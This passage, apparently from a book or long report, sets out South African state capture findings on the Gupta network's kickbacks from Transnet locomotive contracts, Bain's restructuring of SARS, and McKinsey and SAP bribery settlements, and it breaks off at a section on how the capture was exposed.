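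Denel's finances had improved under Saloojee, and the company wasn't failing or in need of rescue. Zondo's volume on Denel examines how it came to decline so badly, Daily Maverick (2022) reported. The joint venture never did any business because the finance ministry refused to approve it.

### An offer of the finance ministry

The finance ministry, or National Treasury, could obstruct the network at many points. It writes the general rules for public procurement and decides whether the state will guarantee loans to companies such as Eskom.

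Mcebisi Jonas, then deputy finance minister, told the Commission that Duduzane Zuma and the businessman Fana Hlongwane brought him to a meeting at the Saxonwold compound on 23 October 2015. He said one of the Gupta brothers told him there that the family would make him finance minister. In return, he was to remove senior Treasury officials who stood in the family's way. Jonas said the man offered him R600 million, and R600,000 at once if he had a bag to carry it in. He refused and left.

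Duduzane Zuma and Hlongwane confirmed that the meeting took place, but they and the Guptas denied that anyone made an offer. The Commission believed Jonas. He had told the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, about the offer soon after the meeting, well before he went public in March 2016.

On 9 December 2015 Zuma dismissed Nene and appointed Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. Van Rooyen's phone records placed him in the Saxonwold area several times shortly before his appointment, including the day before Zuma announced it. He arrived at the Treasury with two advisers its officials didn't know, one of whom came from a group of financial firms linked to Essa.

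The Guptas may not have been the only reason for Nene's dismissal. Nene believed Zuma dismissed him for refusing to support a plan to buy Russian nuclear power stations, which might have cost around R1 trillion. Zuma's office said at the time that Nene was going to a post at a new development bank, but he never got it. The Guptas' interests and the nuclear plan could both have motivated the dismissal, especially since the Guptas owned a uranium mine.

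This time people outside government noticed within hours. The rand and bank shares fell sharply, and after four days Zuma moved van Rooyen to another ministry and brought back Pravin Gordhan, a former finance minister. The State Capture Commission's *Part IV Vol. 1* calls its chapter on the Treasury "The Attempted Capture of the National Treasury", while *Part IV Vol. 3* is titled "The Capture of Eskom". Investors watch a finance minister every day, but very few people outside Eskom could have said what its head of group capital did.

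Zuma also replaced officials who could have prosecuted the network. In 2015 he removed Mxolisi Nxasana, the national director of public prosecutions, who left with a payment of R17.3 million.

### Transnet: people before contracts

On 7 December 2010, *The New Age* reported that Brian Molefe would be Transnet's next chief executive, although the board hadn't yet chosen anyone. Molefe got the job in February 2011.

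In the same month Transnet agreed to reinstate Gama, whom it had dismissed eight months earlier, and to contribute to his legal costs. The State Capture Commission's *Part II Vol. 1* found political interference in his reinstatement. Transnet also withdrew its lawsuit against the security company whose contract had led to Gama's dismissal, and paid the company R20 million, a payment the Commission calls improper.

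By 2012 the main people involved in buying the locomotives were in place. Molefe ran the group, Singh ran its finances, and Gama ran the freight railway, where Thamsanqa Jiyane was in charge of procurement. Iqbal Sharma, a former trade official whom the Commission describes as a Gupta associate, chaired the board committee that reviewed large purchases. Gigaba had wanted to make Sharma chairman of the whole board, but the cabinet refused. The committee post was almost as useful, since the biggest contracts had to go through the committee.

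Transnet's own specialists could still cause trouble for the network. Its treasury staff knew how to raise large loans, and its engineers knew which locomotives suited which lines. Managers gave much of this work to outside advisers, first the consultancy McKinsey with its local partner Regiments, and later Trillian, a firm Essa controlled. According to Corruption Watch, sidelining the treasury and other capable departments opened the way for these firms. Transnet's treasurer, Mathane Makgatho, objected to paying advisers for work her staff could do, and resigned in late 2014.

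Transnet's advisers served the network in two ways, though a firm spending R50 billion on trains may well need advisers. They took decisions away from employees who might object, and their fees were a source of money. In December 2015 Gama, by then acting chief executive, authorised a payment of R93 million to Trillian for negotiating a R12 billion loan. Corruption Watch quotes Zondo's finding that there was no evidence Trillian had worked on the loan. About 80 percent of the payment, R74 million, went on to Albatime, which the Commission counts as part of the Gupta network. Gama became permanent chief executive soon afterwards, without an open selection process.

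### The 95, 100 and 1,064 locomotives

Transnet usually bought equipment through open tenders, in which any qualified company could bid. Its rules also allowed "confinement", in which managers approached one supplier or a few of their choice, for example because the need was urgent. The network used both methods.

In 2012 Transnet held an open tender for 95 electric locomotives and awarded the contract, worth about R2.7 billion, to China South Rail (CSR), a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. From outside, CSR appeared to have won a competition, but the Commission found that people at Transnet had communicated improperly with CSR during the bidding and had changed the evaluation criteria in its favour.

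Transnet then needed 100 powerful electric locomotives for its coal line. Francis Callard, an engineer at Transnet, prepared a case for buying them by confinement (without an open tender) from Mitsui, a Japanese company whose locomotives already worked on that line. By the time the proposal reached the board in January 2014, CSR had replaced Mitsui. The estimated cost had also risen, from about R3.9 billion to about R4.8 billion, and Transnet signed for R4.4 billion in March. The board could approve a confinement on grounds of urgency, but urgency was a reason to choose Mitsui, because its design was already running and CSR had to adapt one.

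Transnet's purchase of 1,064 locomotives was the largest in its history. In April 2013 the board approved a business case that put the cost at R38.6 billion. On 17 March 2014 Transnet signed contracts with four manufacturers for a total of about R54.5 billion, 41 percent more. The average cost per locomotive rose from about R36 million to about R51 million.

Managers told the board that the R38.6 billion excluded future price increases and the cost of insuring against exchange-rate changes. The Commission found that it included both. TimesLIVE (2022) lists this misrepresentation, which let the managers charge for the same costs twice, first among the kinds of wrongdoing in the purchase. Suppose a budget of R100 already contains R20 for inflation. Directors who believe it contains none may accept R120 as the same price with inflation added. The board approved the higher total in May 2014,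 two months after the managers had signed.

Transnet also asked for faster delivery and split the order among four companies instead of two, which reduced the savings from large production runs. CSR and China North Rail (CNR), another Chinese state-owned company, got more than half of the locomotives. The Commission concluded that the wrongdoing formed a pattern "aimed at favouring CSR and CNR" so that they could pay kickbacks to the Gupta network.

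By February 2022 Transnet had received just over half of what it ordered, according to TimesLIVE:

| Manufacturer | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| CSR | 359 | 260 |
| Bombardier | 240 | 68 |
| General Electric | 233 | 233 |
| CNR | 232 | 22 |
| Total | 1,064 | 583 |

Deliveries of locomotives from the Chinese manufacturers stopped partly because Transnet and the authorities began to challenge the contracts, so exposing the corruption also contributed to the shortage.

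### A fifth of the price

CSR had promised about a fifth of what it earned from Transnet to companies connected with the Guptas. In June 2017, the investigative journalism centre amaBhungane published the figures from leaked emails and documents. The Commission later traced the payments.

| CSR contract | Approximate value | Promised share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 locomotives | R2.7 billion | 20% | R0.5 billion |
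| 100 locomotives | R4.4 billion | 21% | R0.9 billion |
| 359 of the 1,064 | R18.1 billion | 21% | R3.8 billion |

The three amounts total about R5.3 billion. On the largest contract, each locomotive cost about R50 million, of which more than R10 million was for the network.

The payments were presented as fees for advice. Tequesta, a company that Essa ran from Hong Kong, signed a "business development" agreement with CSR for the 359 locomotives. The agreement relieved Tequesta of any duty to prove that it had done any work. An accountant who saw only the title would have had little reason for alarm, because exporters often pay local agents to explain a market or arrange meetings. Daily Maverick reported the Commission's finding that Tequesta received R2.8 billion.

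When Transnet asked CNR to move its assembly work from Pretoria to Durban, CNR made a separate deal with a small company called BEX to negotiate compensation. BEX would receive anything Transnet paid above R580 million, so it gained from any overpayment. Transnet agreed to R647 million, and BEX earned R67 million. The Commission traced the money from BEX into the network's laundering system.

At first that system was simple. Foreign suppliers paid kickbacks directly to Gupta companies in the United Arab Emirates, or to two companies there, JJ Trading and Century General Trading. South African Gupta companies with public contracts also sent their proceeds to the Emirates. The money then moved between several accounts and returned to South Africa disguised as ordinary business income. In 2013, about R30 million in Free State funds meant for a dairy project helped pay for a lavish family wedding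 at the Sun City resort.

As the sums grew, the network moved money through more layers of companies. Payments from CSR went through companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Inside South Africa, advisory firms passed part of their fees to shell companies, which had bank accounts but no real business. The Commission identified four successive groups of these shells between May 2013 and July 2017, the third of which lasted only from May to July 2015. It also described "onshore-offshore bridges", which carried money from the local shells to accounts abroad.

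Some of the money may have been paid in cash. Drivers and bodyguards testified that they had taken Transnet executives and Gigaba to Saxonwold and seen them leave with bags of banknotes. The executives and Gigaba denied it. Cash leaves no bank record, so the evidence for these payments depends much more on witnesses than the evidence for the payments to Tequesta does.

### What each person could see

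Most of these steps were lawful in form because the network acted through people with the power to take them. Zuma could choose his ministers, and Gigaba could propose new directors. A board could suspend an executive during an inquiry, limit a purchase to selected bidders or accept a higher price.

The people around each decision saw only part of the plan. A director who read the January 2014 proposal saw an urgent shortage of locomotives and a manufacturer that had already won a Transnet tender. Callard saw that somebody had replaced Mitsui, but he couldn't see CSR's agreements with companies in Dubai or Hong Kong. A bank clerk might notice large sums passing through a company with no staff without knowing that the money came from payments for trains. Even a manager who broke the rules to favour CSR could have believed that he was helping the minister or speeding up a late project.

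No single step was strong evidence of capture when it happened. All over the world, governments replace ministers and big projects run over budget. Each event was quite likely to occur without a Gupta network behind it, but the combination was unlikely because the same few men kept turning up on different sides of the same deals. Essa, for example, was connected to the suspensions at Eskom, the fees at Transnet and the joint venture at Denel.

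Some clues were public. In December 2010, *The New Age* correctly forecast an appointment that Transnet announced the following February. But a good political reporter might have made the same forecast, and only someone who already suspected the paper's owners would have read it as a sign that they had helped make the choice.

### How the Commission counted R57 billion

Paul Holden, who traced the money for the Commission, calculated that the state had spent about R57 billion on contracts tainted by the network, most of it from Transnet and Eskom. His earlier total was about R49 billion. TimesLIVE's *Cost of Gupta state capture rises to R57bn* (2021) reports that he then added payments he had left out, including R1 billion from Transnet to Regiments and Trillian, further payments from Eskom, and the water department's payments to *The New Age*.

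The R57 billion total covers what public bodies paid to companies the network controlled and on contracts from which it took a cut. It counts each payment in full, whether or not the state got anything for it. If Transnet paid R100 for a locomotive and the manufacturer passed on R21 to the network, all R100 counts as tainted. Holden calculated that R16.2 billion of the total, about 28 percent, reached the Gupta network directly or indirectly.

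Neither figure measures the damage to South Africa. R57 billion overstates what disappeared, because Transnet did receive hundreds of locomotives and Eskom did receive coal. But both figures leave out indirect losses, such as freight that Transnet couldn't carry and the higher interest that Eskom paid once lenders distrusted its management. In 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa suggested that state capture might have cost more than R500 billion. Estimates of that size are meant to include the wider economic harm, and they depend on guesses about how South Africa would have done without state capture.

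### What the accused reply

Zuma testified for a few days in July 2019. He said the Guptas were friends who had done nothing unlawful, and that he was the victim of a long conspiracy by intelligence agencies. He later refused to answer questions. The Guptas have always denied wrongdoing.

Molefe gave the most specific defence of the locomotive price. He told the Commission that R38.6 billion was only an estimate, that the bidders had offered R44 billion, and that R54 billion was a fixed price, reached after negotiations, which protected Transnet from inflation and exchange-rate changes for seven years (George Herald, 2021).

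The Commission found that the estimate Molefe started from already allowed for inflation and exchange-rate costs, so they can't explain why the final price was so far above it. Faster delivery should also have left less inflation to insure against. The last step, from R44 billion to R54 billion, isn't absurd on its own. South African inflation was around 6 percent a year, so if Transnet had to wait three and a half years for the average locomotive, prices would rise by about 23 percent, and a railway might sensibly pay that much for certainty. But Molefe's explanation also doesn't account for CSR's promise to pay 21 percent to Tequesta.

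Gigaba said he had acted properly as minister. The Commission found neither his testimony nor Molefe's denials credible. Linda Mabaso, who chaired Transnet's board when Gama became permanent chief executive, said in an affidavit that her board hadn't known about his earlier misconduct. Newspapers had reported Gama's dismissal, so this is hard to accept, though a board that asked few questions might have missed it.

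A commission of inquiry can make findings on weaker proof than a criminal court needs. Gigaba, Molefe, Singh, Gama and Jiyane face corruption charges over all three locomotive purchases. The NPA announced in January 2026 that the case was moving to the High Court (*Corruption case against Dr Gigaba and former Transnet executives*, 2026).

### Theft or a political project

*Betrayal of the Promise*, published in May 2017 by Haroon Bhorat, Ivor Chipkin, Mark Swilling and other South African academics, gave a different account of the same events more than a year before the Commission heard its first witness. It argues that the word "corruption" understates what had happened, and that a political faction around Zuma had set out to change how the state worked, with the Guptas as its brokers. It calls the result a "silent coup". Chipkin and Swilling developed the argument in their book *Shadow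 State* (2018).

The account in *Betrayal of the Promise* begins with a real grievance. White South Africans still owned most of the economy long after apartheid ended, and many in the ANC thought that the constitution's procurement rules and the Treasury's caution were holding back black-owned business. Transnet and Eskom had enormous budgets, and a government that controlled their purchasing could use it to create a class of black industrialists. Because the rules stood in the way, a faction of the party moved the real decisions into informal networks while the official institutions carried on in public. *Betrayal of the Promise* calls these networks the shadow state.

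This helps explain why so many people cooperated. R600 million might tempt a deputy minister, but the network probably didn't pay everyone who looked away. Some probably thought they were helping to break up an unfair economy, and that critics of Molefe or Gigaba were defending white business. This also fits the attacks on the Treasury, which had enemies in the ANC long before the Guptas took an interest in it.

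The payments fit less well with the aim of building up black industry. A fifth of CSR's price went to companies in Dubai and Hong Kong rather than to factories or new suppliers in South Africa. The Guptas also paid for some of the political language. In 2016 their main company hired the British public relations firm Bell Pottinger, whose campaign attacked "white monopoly capital" and presented the family's critics as defenders of it.

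Chipkin and Swilling don't deny the theft, but they argue that the political project came first and made it possible. The two motives could easily exist in the same government, or even in the same person. An official could have supported the purchase of the first 95 locomotives because he wanted a stronger public railway, without learning that CSR had promised away 20 percent of the price.

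## Bain, McKinsey and SAP: outside firms inside South African public bodies

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) collects almost all the state's revenue and has about 14,000 employees. In 2014 it was one of the best-run public bodies in the country. When the International Monetary Fund compared it with good international practice that year, SARS met the standard on 15 of 27 indicators and fell one step short on another 11. By 2018 it had stopped modernising its computer systems and many of its senior investigators had left. President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a retired judge, Robert Nugent, to find out what had gone wrong.

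Nugent found that the South African office of Bain & Company, a management consultancy based in Boston, had planned a takeover of SARS with the man who was about to run it. The Guptas hardly appear in this case, and its main link with Transnet and Eskom is President Zuma, who had the power to appoint the head of SARS. Bain redesigned SARS itself, though it earned far less than the companies that sold Transnet its locomotives.

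### Meetings with the president

Vittorio Massone, who ran Bain's South African office, first met Zuma on 11 August 2012. The Nugent Commission's *Final Report* (2018) says they discussed Project Phoenix, Bain's plan to win work from public institutions across the country. Within a year Bain had a R91.1 million contract with Telkom, the partly state-owned telephone company, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Bain & Company*. Zondo's Commission counted about 17 meetings between Massone and Zuma by July 2014, though Bain counted 12. Daily Maverick reported that they met after hours and never in an official workplace.

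In its reply to Nugent, Bain & Company (2018) said that other respected business leaders seemed to have attended most of the meetings, which aimed to help the government with policy on subjects such as energy and infrastructure. Presidents do meet business leaders, but Bain had removed its name and logo from the documents it presented, which is odd for a firm that was advertising its services. One of its proposals was a single agency to buy goods and services for the whole government, which would have left anyone who wanted to control public contracts with only one agency to capture.

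Bain also paid for introductions. In November 2013 it contracted Ambrobrite, a small company whose two owners, one of them a television producer, were close to senior politicians. At R3.6 million a year, Ambrobrite was the second most expensive of Bain's 53 outside advisers worldwide. The contract cited "intelligence" from Ambrobrite that several state bodies would soon change their leaders and need restructuring. SARS was on the shortlist of targets.

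Some of Massone's colleagues objected. A finance director in London wrote that the situation seemed "very dodgy", and the firm's global head of marketing asked how the arrangement would look if it became public. Massone tried to reassure them by saying that the two men would simply tell Bain about changes in key positions at a few organisations, but advance news of public appointments should itself have worried them.

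### Planning before the appointment

SARS had been without a permanent head, or commissioner, since July 2013. One of Ambrobrite's owners introduced Massone to Tom Moyane, a former head of the prison service who wanted the job, and they met that October. Bain had already made 26 slides about SARS from public information. In them it called for a "profound strategy refresh", although it had never worked for SARS and had very little experience with tax agencies.

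A few months later, Massone wrote in a performance review that Moyane had pitched Bain's document on SARS to the president and would most likely get the job. On 4 April 2014, the day after a meeting with Zuma, Massone emailed a colleague that SARS was a go, "right after the elections". He later swore in an affidavit that he and Zuma had never discussed SARS. Zuma gave Moyane the job in September 2014, after more than 120 people had applied.

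In June 2014 Bain showed Moyane a plan for his first 100 days as commissioner. Bain recommended reviewing the computer systems and "testing" the chief operating officer, Barry Hore. On another slide, Bain advised Moyane to identify people who might hamper change, and to decide which of them to watch and which "to neutralize". Later that month Bain and Moyane discussed a possible organisation chart, which closely resembled the structure Bain recommended the following year.

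Bain describes these meetings as coaching. Consultancies help executives prepare for new jobs, and a newcomer might reasonably ask who is likely to oppose his plans. But Athol Williams, a former Bain consultant whom the firm hired in 2018 to oversee its own investigation, told Zondo's Commission that Bain would typically give such a plan only to someone it knew had the job. The plan's detail also surprised him, and he suspected that someone inside SARS had supplied information. The Commission concluded that Jonas Makwakwa, a senior SARS official, had apparently done so. Moyane denied that he had meant to neutralise anybody.

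Carpenter and Moss's test of intent is easier to apply at SARS than in most of the earlier cases, because much of the evidence is in emails and slides that Bain's staff wrote months before Moyane took office.

### A discounted first contract

SARS still needed a lawful way to hire Bain. It first tried to join Telkom's existing contract with the firm. Massone told Telkom's chief executive that this would avoid "long and complicated tender processes". When that plan failed, SARS invited five consultancies on 11 December 2014 to compete for an initial study, and Bain had finished its pricing by the next day. The Zondo Commission found that SARS had based the invitation on a draft by a Bain partner.

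Bain cut its normal rates by 50 percent and bid R2.38 million, slightly below the next cheapest bid. Massone told his colleagues to show the full rates in the document and say the discount applied only to the first phase, because otherwise it would be "tricky" to raise the rates later.

The committee that approved the contract was told that SARS would invite new bids for any later work. Instead, SARS gave Bain the second phase without a competition, under a rule meant for emergencies or services only one supplier can provide, though neither condition applied. Bain received about R164 million for this phase, and its six-week job grew to 27 months.

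For the second phase, Bain discounted its normal rates by 12 percent at first and about 19 percent later. The same work would have cost between R93 million and R101 million at the half-price rates that had won Bain the first phase. SARS never asked another firm for a price, though another firm might not have matched those rates over a long project. SARS's finance chief testified that suppliers quite often make a cheap first offer when they expect more work. Nugent recommended that the Treasury review the practice.

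In June 2016 Bain wanted a third phase, again without competition. It argued that without this phase the first two would be worthless and SARS would have wasted its money. Williams testified that the third phase was about something different. A public body that accepts this kind of argument will find it hard to change suppliers partway through a project, even when the work is going badly.

### A diagnosis with the answer in hand

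Bain's first contract was officially for a "diagnostic" of how well SARS worked, which took about six weeks. But Bain had been discussing a new organisation chart with Moyane since the previous June, before the diagnostic could show whether SARS needed one.

Moyane told the consultants whom they could talk to, and Makwakwa headed the committee that supervised them. Every manager who testified to Nugent said that Bain had consulted them only briefly, often through junior staff, or not at all. Rae Vivier, who ran customs and had helped modernise it, said that nobody from Bain spoke to her.

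SARS had some reason to change. In 2014 the acting commissioner, Ivan Pillay, had already discussed the way it operated with his executives and planned to adjust it. But his plan kept the basic structure, and staff who had worked on it told Nugent they never expected a radical reorganisation. Bain later admitted it had overstated the need for one.

Bain presented four possible structures. Moyane demanded changes, and SARS adopted a fifth, which put individual and corporate taxes into a single division. Moyane later put Makwakwa in charge of this division, and so of all taxpayers' affairs. The advisory board approved the new structure after a presentation of no more than an hour and some discussion. The board's chairman, a judge, acknowledged that he hadn't known how SARS was previously organised.

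### The managers who left

Hore resigned on 1 December 2014, weeks before Bain had a contract. About 70 percent of operations staff reported to him, and he had spent a decade modernising the computer systems. Moyane had dissolved the executive committee in front of Hore's subordinates and had then suspended the modernisation programme without consulting him. Two days after the resignation, Massone wrote to a colleague, "Now I'm scared by Tom".

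This email counts both for and against Bain. Massone seems surprised at how quickly Moyane had removed someone he had thought untouchable, so he may not have expected the plan to be so brutal. But he knew before he bid for the contract what kind of client he was dealing with. He told Nugent that Bain hadn't understood this at the time, which the email makes hard to believe.

Others left because of allegations in the *Sunday Times*. From August 2014 the newspaper published more than 30 articles about an alleged "rogue unit" of SARS investigators, who had supposedly spied on Zuma and run a brothel. Moyane treated the story as true, and SARS suspended Pillay and several colleagues. By the end of May 2015 Pillay had resigned, as had the head of strategic planning, two leaders of enforcement and the agency's spokesman. The newspaper withdrew its claims and apologised in 2016, and the High Court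 ruled in 2020 that the unit had been lawful.

Luther Lebelo, who handled employee relations at SARS, said that four of them had left because they feared disciplinary hearings. Nugent was willing to assume this was true but thought the hearings were themselves a way to get rid of them. In April 2015 SARS's own barristers recommended putting the rogue-unit charges against Pillay on hold because the evidence was far from conclusive, but SARS told them to proceed.

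Under the new structure, managers could then lose their jobs without anyone having to accuse them of anything. About 200 lost their positions and had to apply for others. Many ended up as "specialists" with no job description and nothing to do. Sunita Manik, who had run the office for large companies, was the only candidate for a post in the new structure and met its criteria, but SARS didn't appoint her. She eventually resigned after 23 years.

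### The units that disappeared

Before 2015 SARS had a Large Business Centre, which dealt with the companies that paid about 30 percent of the revenue it collected. Each industry had a manager who knew it well and could call on auditors and lawyers in the same office. Bain's structure moved the auditors to an audit division and the lawyers to a legal division. Large companies no longer had one office to deal with, and no team at SARS saw their affairs as a whole.

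SARS also closed the enforcement units that investigated organised crime and politically sensitive cases, and moved their staff to separate departments. One employee discovered that her unit no longer existed when she saw a new manager's name on the electronic leave system. The group that measured where taxpayers were breaking the rules disappeared too.

Work slowed down. An order to stop a group of companies from hiding its assets now needed eight to twelve signatures, up from about four to six. Lawyers who used to get permission to act within two days could wait months. Customs inspections took 23 days in 2018, compared with two in 2013.

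Massone said that the structure would have worked if the divisions had cooperated. Nugent accepted that specialist divisions can be effective, and many large organisations have them. He objected that Bain had copied "best practice" from abroad without learning why South Africa did things differently. He also pointed out that having one team follow a case from the first audit to the courtroom is a check on corruption, because its members can see when someone drops the case without a good reason. After the break-up, each employee saw only part of a case.

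### How much tax South Africa lost

Moyane told Zondo's Commission that SARS had achieved its best results ever during its work with Bain. In 2015/16, he also became the first commissioner to collect R1 trillion in a year. Pravin Gordhan, who had run SARS before becoming finance minister, replied that inflation and economic growth would have taken any commissioner past that mark. SARS had collected R986 billion the year before, so the total only had to grow by 1.4 percent.

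Revenue shortfalls are no easier to interpret. In October 2017 the Treasury predicted that tax revenue for the year would be R50.8 billion below the budget forecast. The economy was growing slowly and the forecast may have been too optimistic, so the shortfall doesn't measure what Bain or Moyane cost the country.

Randall Carolissen, who analysed revenue at SARS, told Nugent that the economy drives tax collection, so an analyst has to allow for it first and then for changes in tax rates. For example, if the economy and tax revenue both grow by 6 percent in a year when higher tax rates should have added another 2 percent, the total looks normal, but SARS has collected less than it should have. Carolissen believed that weaker compliance and internal inefficiency had seriously reduced revenue.

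Even then, the loss has several possible causes. Bain's structure slowed the work, but Moyane also drove out experienced people, and scandal may have made taxpayers less willing to pay. A representative of tax advisers told Nugent that clients were pressing advisers harder to leave out income and claim doubtful expenses.

The evidence from tobacco is narrower and better. Johann van Loggerenberg, who had led the enforcement units, testified that tobacco excise revenue rose from R10.8 billion in 2011/12 to R13.1 billion while SARS was running a project against cigarette smuggling. He said the revenue fell by 15 percent after the project stopped. He was defending his own work, and changes in smoking and excise rates also affect this revenue. But the timing fits his account, and Nugent heard independently that illicit cigarette traders now operated with little constraint. Another official thought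 that slow debt enforcement had cost possibly hundreds of millions of rand. These figures cannot be added together to calculate how much money SARS lost because of Bain.

### What the inquiries found and how Bain replied

Nugent called the events a "premeditated offensive against SARS", planned by Bain's local office so that Moyane could seize the agency. He thought Moyane wanted control and Bain wanted money. He had no evidence that Bain's head office was complicit, but he held it responsible for work done under its name. He recommended that prosecutors consider fraud charges over the first contract, because SARS's committees and the finance minister hadn't known about the earlier planning.

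Zondo's Commission adopted Nugent's findings and added Williams's documents, which showed more of Zuma's part. It called SARS a clear example of state capture and found that Zuma and Moyane had played critical roles. It also noted that nearly all the investigations that stopped had involved people with political connections. This suggests who may have gained from a weaker SARS, though it doesn't prove that Zuma wanted to protect each of them. The Commission recommended an investigation of all Bain's contracts with the state, a perjury charge against Moyane, and an open process for choosing future SARS commissioners.

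In its 2018 reply, Bain & Company admitted three significant mistakes in the project. It had exaggerated the need for change, accepted a narrow role after Moyane rewrote its proposed structure, and stayed until March 2017. By late 2016, it said, it "either knew, or should have known" that he had a different agenda. It also conceded that it had known about the request for proposals in advance, so its part in the tender might have been irregular. But it insisted it had been an "unwitting participant" with no motive to damage SARS.

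The last point is plausible, because a consultancy gains little from ruining a famous client, and Nugent himself thought that Bain's interest was money. But Bain could still have knowingly joined a plan for Moyane to take control of SARS, without caring much what happened to it afterwards. The email about Hore and the advice on whom to neutralise don't fit the claim that Bain was "unwitting" about such a plan.

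Bain also puts much of the blame on Massone. On its website, it lists his meetings with Zuma and Moyane and his hiring of an outside adviser as errors of judgement, and says he was untruthful with Nugent and the firm. But at least two other partners took part in the planning, and those two were still at Bain when Nugent reported. Neither testified in person. Massone returned to Italy, citing illness, before Nugent could question him a second time. Bain later applied to cross-examine Williams, but withdrew when Zondo said it would have to give its own full version of events.

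### Repayment, bans and an open investigation

In November 2018, Bain repaid the roughly R166 million it had earned from the two phases, plus interest, for a total of just under R217 million. Nugent wrote that repayment without full disclosure was marketing, and that South Africans needed to know what had happened to their institutions.

In 2022, South Africa's Treasury banned Bain from state contracts for ten years, saying the firm had "engaged in corrupt and fraudulent practices" (Creamer Media, *Bain locked in legal battle over decade long South African ban*, 2025). Bain challenged the ban in court. Marrian (2025), in *Bain exits but its legal challenge to ban is a pain*, reported that the case was also delaying bans on other implicated companies. Britain imposed its own three-year ban but reversed it after Bain brought a legal challenge. Bain closed its South African consultancy in 2025.

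Prosecutors have been slower, and in May 2026 they still hadn't decided whether to charge anyone, more than seven years after Nugent's recommendation. They had hired forensic specialists and said parts of the investigation were nearly finished, according to the Sunday Times' *NPA calls in private-sector expertise in Sars capture probe* (2026). Bain was cooperating. A spokesman for Zuma's party said Zuma had always denied any improper dealings with business people.

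### McKinsey at Transnet and Eskom

McKinsey, another American consultancy, worked at Transnet and Eskom alongside local firms, including Regiments and later Essa's firm, Trillian. It did so partly because the state companies wanted suppliers to share work with black-owned businesses.

In December 2024 McKinsey's South African subsidiary settled a criminal case with the US Department of Justice, which can prosecute companies with American ties for bribing foreign officials. The subsidiary admitted conspiring to bribe officials at Transnet and Eskom between 2012 and 2016. A senior partner, Vikas Sagar, obtained confidential information about upcoming contracts. The subsidiary then bid for them through him, knowing that its local partners would pay part of their fees to officials. The contracts produced about $85 million in profit.

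The subsidiary agreed to a penalty of $122.85 million, up to half of which could be offset by payments to South Africa. In return, the department deferred prosecution for three years and agreed to drop the charge after that if the company kept to the terms. South African prosecutors announced their own settlement for more than R1.1 billion. Sagar had already pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022. McKinsey said he had concealed his conduct from the firm.

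In 2016 and 2017 Eskom paid about R1 billion to McKinsey and about R600 million to Trillian for a programme in which the advisers' fees depended on the savings they promised. Trillian had no contract with Eskom, but Sagar had signed a letter that described it as McKinsey's subcontractor and allowed Eskom to pay it directly. McKinsey never completed a contract with Trillian either. An unknown firm without this link to McKinsey would normally have faced hard questions about a R600 million bill. McKinsey ended the relationship in 2016 after its own checks on Trillian, and repaid its Eskom fees in 2018.

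### SAP's commissions

SAP is a German company whose software large organisations use to manage their accounts, staff and purchasing. In July 2017 amaBhungane published an agreement in which SAP promised a 10 percent commission to CAD House, a Gupta-controlled company that sold 3D printers, if Transnet signed a software contract worth at least R100 million. Like Tequesta's fees from CSR, this could pass for an ordinary agent's commission, although Transnet was already a well-known customer and a seller of 3D printers had no obvious expertise in accounting software.

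SAP first denied wrongdoing, then reported irregularities to the American authorities and settled with them in January 2024. It admitted that from about 2013 to 2017 it had used agents to bribe South African officials and falsified its records to gain advantages in contracts with Eskom, the water department and the cities of Johannesburg and Tshwane. The bribes included cash, bank transfers and political contributions. A parallel order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies listed on American stock exchanges, also covered SAP's business with Transnet.

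Newspapers reported SAP's settlement as more than $220 million, which combines a criminal penalty of $118.8 million and a forfeiture of about $103.4 million. It covers bribery in Indonesia as well as South Africa. The Securities and Exchange Commission separately ordered SAP to give up about $98 million in profits and interest from conduct in seven countries. The authorities credited some of these payments against each other, so SAP paid less than their total. South African authorities announced a settlement worth about R2.2 billion.

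### Access, credibility and judgement

These firms did three things for the people capturing public bodies. The simplest was to pay for access. SAP's commissions and bribes paid by McKinsey's partners bought contracts, while Bain paid Ambrobrite for introductions and early news of appointments. Payment for an introduction can be legal, and neither inquiry's findings about Bain depend on proof that it bribed an official. When a payment does buy a contract, it usually leaves a trail for investigators to follow, and a court can fine the company or order it to repay.

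A firm can lend credibility without being bribed. McKinsey's name made Trillian look like a serious adviser, and Bain's talk of best practice gave Moyane a respectable reason to break up SARS. The accounting firm KPMG lent credibility to the rogue-unit story in a report that Moyane commissioned. Marrian argues that KPMG's role was considerably worse than Bain's because its findings weren't independent. KPMG withdrew its conclusions in 2017, but the people it had helped to discredit had left SARS two years earlier. Some consultants who lend their firm's name this way may believe in their work. For example, a junior analyst at SARS could have thought she was improving tax collection.

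Bain went further and replaced some of SARS's own judgement. Its partners helped to decide that SARS had a problem, drafted the terms for studying it and designed the solution. SARS adopted the plan before the managers who knew the organisation saw it. An agency can also lose its judgement without corruption, if it relies on consultants or an AI supplier for so long that nobody on its staff can check the advice. This harm is harder to undo than an inflated price, since SARS could recover its R217 million in one payment but had to rebuild its investigation teams person by person.

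However, Bain never had the final say. When Moyane disliked its four proposed structures, he imposed a fifth. Bain displaced the judgement of the managers below Moyane, who could have told the board and the minister what the new structure would destroy.

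## How South Africa's capture was exposed and how much was reversed

South Africans knew that the Guptas were close to President Zuma long before anyone could prove what the family gained from it. Newspapers were writing about the Guptas' influence by early 2011, and opposition members of parliament began asking about it the same year. The public did not see proof until June 2017 that a Transnet supplier had promised the family a share of its price. In the six years between, Transnet ordered its 1,064 locomotives, Bain redesigned SARS and Tegeta bought its coal mine.

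### A public friendship

The early reports relied heavily on people in the ANC and the government who wouldn't give their names. Anonymity protected these sources but made the stories easy for Zuma's office to dismiss. Reporters could show who visited whom, but not that a visit to Saxonwold had led to an appointment or a contract.

In April 2013 a private plane carrying about 200 guests to a Gupta family wedding landed at Waterkloof, a military air base, without the armed forces' permission. *Commissions, Corruption and State Capture* (February and Mirzoyev, 2024) recounts that an internal military investigation blamed Zuma's chief of protocol and two air force officials. The military quietly dropped the charges against the two officials, and the chief of protocol became ambassador to the Netherlands. Zuma denied approving the landing. The incident made the Guptas widely known, but nobody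 had established why officials would take such a risk for them.

In March 2016, Mcebisi Jonas became the first senior official to publicly describe an offer from the family. The ANC then invited others with similar experiences to contact its secretary-general, Gwede Mantashe. Eight people did, but only one would put his account in writing, and the party dropped the matter by the end of May.

### The banks close the accounts

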